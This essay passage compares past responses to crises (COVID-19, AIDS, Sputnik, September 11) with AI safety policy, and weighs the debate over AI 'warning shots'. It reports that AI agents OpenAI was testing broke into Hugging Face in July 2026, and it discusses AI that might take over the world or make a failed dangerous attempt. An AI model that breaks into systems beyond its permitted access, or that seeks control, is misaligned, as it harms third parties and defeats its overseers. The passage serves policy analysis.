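**COVID-19 and redeployment.** AI has plenty of researchers who could switch to safety. In 2020, 1.7 percent of physicists and astronomers switched to COVID-19 research. If the same share of AI researchers switched to safety, that would be 850 to 3,400 people, assuming a field of 50,000 to 200,000. Even the lower number is larger than McAleese's estimate of 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety.

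The parallel with COVID-19 fails on incentives, because AI researchers' usual work is well paid and growing. Myers's finding that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change direction is therefore probably a better guide than the rush into COVID-19 research in 2020. Counting contributors could also greatly overstate a rush into AI safety if many of them wrote only one paper. Researchers outside the leading companies may lack access to the most capable models.

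**AIDS and organised pressure.** The public is worried about AI. In a September poll reported in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November midterms in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

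Concern about AI is less focused than AIDS activism was. For example, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, but these measures may reduce electricity bills without making any AI system safer. The people a future AI disaster might harm also have no leverage like that of AIDS patients, whom researchers needed for drug trials.

Employees of AI companies may have some leverage. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that three senators from both parties began negotiating an AI safety bill largely because a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI developer. But employees depend on their companies for pay, and a company can replace someone who leaves more easily than a clinical trial can replace its patients.

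**The parallel with Sputnik and rivalry** holds well. President Trump sees AI as critical to global competition and has resisted measures that might slow the industry. In November 2026, a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive drew attention to AI chip sales to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions to the yearly defence bill. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a binding rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. There was no comparable agreement on safety standards for American developers.

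The US government had to pay for most of the space race, but companies already pay for the AI race. The government can therefore speed up the AI race without spending money, by declining to regulate it. Companies also compete with one another, so a truce with China would not by itself slow them down.

An AI developer that releases a poorly controlled system, like a company that sells insecure software, gets the revenue while other people may bear much of the damage. The case for liability is therefore similar. But liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay damages larger than its value, and nobody could collect them after a large enough disaster.

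In another respect AI is easier to regulate, because very few companies can train the most capable models, just as a few companies made much of the world's CFCs. A bill now before Congress applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year for the bill to apply.

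Nuclear arms control took about fifteen years to develop a working theory. AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage AI, has developed at a similar pace. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recalls that he did not know what "AI governance" meant when he met one of the field's founders ten years earlier, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners.

AI researchers can learn faster than nuclear strategists did because they can experiment on current systems, while the strategists could not test their theories in a small nuclear war. But AI researchers' results may also go out of date faster. The 1950s theory of surprise attack still applied when governments signed the ABM Treaty in 1972, whereas the kind of AI that now worries governments barely existed nine years ago. Ord expects the core technology to change again if powerful AI takes another nine years to arrive.

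### Comparing the clocks

One measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a system can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. If that length doubles every four months, as some recent estimates suggest, it would double six times in two years. The table shows how much it would grow, at this rate and a slower one, during some of the lags in earlier surges.

| Lag | Months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
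|---|---|---|---|
| First report of COVID-19 to plateau in papers | 5 | 2.4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Sputnik to NASA's opening | 12 | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| First reports of AIDS to dedicated appropriation | 25 | 76-fold | 12-fold |
| September 11 attacks to Project BioShield Act | 34 | 362-fold | 29-fold |

At the faster rate, if AI systems could do one-hour tasks when an alarming event occurred, they could do tasks of nearly two working weeks by the time an appropriation arrived, assuming it took as long as the one for AIDS. A law written for the earlier systems might fit the later ones badly. But a system that handles tasks 76 times as long is not necessarily 76 times as dangerous, and the trend could slow well before the end of any of these periods.

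Many forecasters expect more time than this arithmetic suggests. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives a median of 2045 for the automation of all remote work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting powerful AI soon, gives a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but a 10 percent chance that it will take more than 25 years. These forecasts are for different events, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

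If Ord's median is right, a two-year delay in funding would be harmful but tolerable, while a profession that took fifteen years to develop would come too late. Ord does not recommend planning around the median. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. He wants governments to prepare more for early arrival, but suspects that people already working on AI safety may be giving it too much weight. Founding a research field or training students takes years to produce results, but could be very valuable if transformative AI arrives later.

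### What followed the 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The table sorts the American responses up to early December, counting bills as proposals until they pass.

| Kind of response | What followed |
|---|---|
| Statements and proposals | AI Kill Switch Act introduced (23 July); senators of both parties question OpenAI (September); American AI Security Act introduced (10 November); AI safety caucus formed in the House (November) |
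| Voluntary measures | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training (18 August) and a further pause (September); six companies sign a White House accord (29 September) and set dates for some of its controls (3 December) |
| Binding law | No federal law on AI safety |
| Money and staff | The cybersecurity agency CISA adds more than 200 people; Senate appropriators propose about $2.68 billion for it (12 November) |

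The table leaves out measures that were already under way before the break-in. Illinois enacted its law on advanced AI on 6 July, days earlier. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists laws in California and New York, but California's had been in force since January. President Trump's order on voluntary government testing dates from 2 June. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on overseeing advanced AI, grew out of a June draft. Including these measures would make the response look much more substantial.

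Lawmakers responded quickly after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Two days later, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. By September, senators were demanding information from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

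The bill may be less accurate because it came so quickly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill's reporting duty might not have applied to the event that prompted it. The bill was still in committee in late November, so Congress could fix this.

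The White House accord produced more definite commitments, but it remains voluntary. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These dates will let outsiders check whether the companies have kept their commitments. Other incidents and warnings from AI executives also came before the accord, so it was not purely a response to July. OpenAI's September pause likewise followed a separate incident.

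Spending on AI safety is harder to assess because companies and foundations may have increased it without publishing figures. Congress has not yet appropriated the money in the Senate proposal described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The proposal would also give CISA less than the $2.9 billion it received in fiscal 2024, and much of the apparent growth would therefore reverse earlier cuts. CISA defends networks against all kinds of attackers, so extra staff there do not work mainly on controlling AI.

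Tam, in *United States*, wrote in November that the main federal proposals had not become law. A delay of less than five months does not show that the response has failed, since dedicated money for AIDS research took much longer to arrive. But Congress acted within a week of the September 11 attacks, so legislators can move much faster when they agree there is an emergency. Nobody is known to have died in the July break-in, and few people outside the industry noticed any disruption.

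The elections made a federal law more likely by giving Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. Trump can still veto bills, and legislators disagree about whether federal rules should override state ones. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing some duties of their own on developers. Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the Kill Switch Act, wants federal standards to be a minimum that states can exceed. A federal law could therefore add to the count of laws while leaving some developers with weaker duties than they have now.

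### The debate on warning shots

Writers on AI use "warning shot" to mean an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future risk believable. People who expect warning shots to open policy windows point out that governments rarely regulate a danger that has never appeared. After an incident, legislators can respond to an actual failure instead of a prediction. Partial failures also seem more likely now than they did to early writers on AI risk, because current systems are very capable at some tasks and poor at others, so a system might attempt something dangerous and fail.

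Their advice resembles Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs. They want advocates to draft laws before an incident, get to know officials, and set up reporting systems and whistleblower channels so that companies cannot keep incidents secret. They also want to explain the general danger beforehand, since people may otherwise treat an incident as one company's mistake. Some add that engineers can learn from accidents, as they have from investigations of plane crashes, which have made flying safer.

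Sceptics doubt that AI will provide a useful warning before a catastrophe. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that an AI smart enough to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so a visible disaster would probably involve a weaker system. Companies could also draw the wrong lesson from such a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, developers might say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

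Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that engineers would learn as much from AI accidents as they do from accidents in other fields. NASA could trace the fatal Apollo 1 fire of 1967 to probable causes because its engineers understood every part of the spacecraft. AI developers train their systems instead of designing each part, and they often respond to bad behaviour by retraining the system until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

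Near misses are also easy to dismiss, because the same incident can persuade one person that disaster was close and another that the safeguards work. *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that political groups now get their information from such different sources that they may not agree on what happened. The bipartisan bills of 2026 are some evidence against this, at least among legislators.

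Sceptics who share MIRI's position list several conditions for a useful warning shot. It must be likely to happen, come early enough, make a strong impression, be sudden and unexpected, be clearly linked to AI, and turn people against further AI development. A workable policy must also be ready. They grade several possible events on every condition except policy readiness, and the table summarises their reasoning.

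| Event | Conditions it would probably meet | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic caused with AI's help | Sudden, unexpected, strong impression | Nobody may be able to prove AI's role; people may want more AI for medicine |
| AI in military command | Already happening | Secret and gradual; armed forces would want more of it |
| Armed robots used against people | Strong impression | Gradual; people may blame the police or the robot's maker |
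| AI-designed drone software | Strong impression on military observers | Rival countries may invest more |
| AI-assisted attack on vital services | Strong impression, AI's role fairly easy to detect | People half expect it; they may want AI for defence |

Every event in the table might lead to demand for more AI. This is a serious problem if the only acceptable response is to halt the development of more capable systems, as MIRI wants, but it matters less if mandatory audits or better laboratory security would count as progress. People therefore disagree about warning shots partly because they disagree about which policies would be enough.

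The July break-in was clearly linked to AI and surprised many people, but it made much less of an impression than a pandemic or a power cut would. It still led to proposals to restrict AI as well as calls for better cyber defence, so the sceptics' fear that every incident will simply speed up development seems exaggerated. The evidence so far gives more support to their doubt that alarm leads to binding rules.

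Yudkowsky and Soares allow that warning shots could help. They note that the United States responded to the September 11 attacks by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. A minor AI disaster might similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) if enough officials were ready to propose one. The Iraq example is also a reason for caution, because prepared advocates can use a crisis to pass a bad policy as easily as a good one.

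Both sides recommend preparing now, and they differ mainly on whether it is safe to wait for an event before asking for strong measures. Whether waiting is safe depends partly on how late the event comes. An event one year before dangerous systems arrived might leave time to open a new agency with existing staff, as the United States did after Sputnik, but not to train a new generation of experts.
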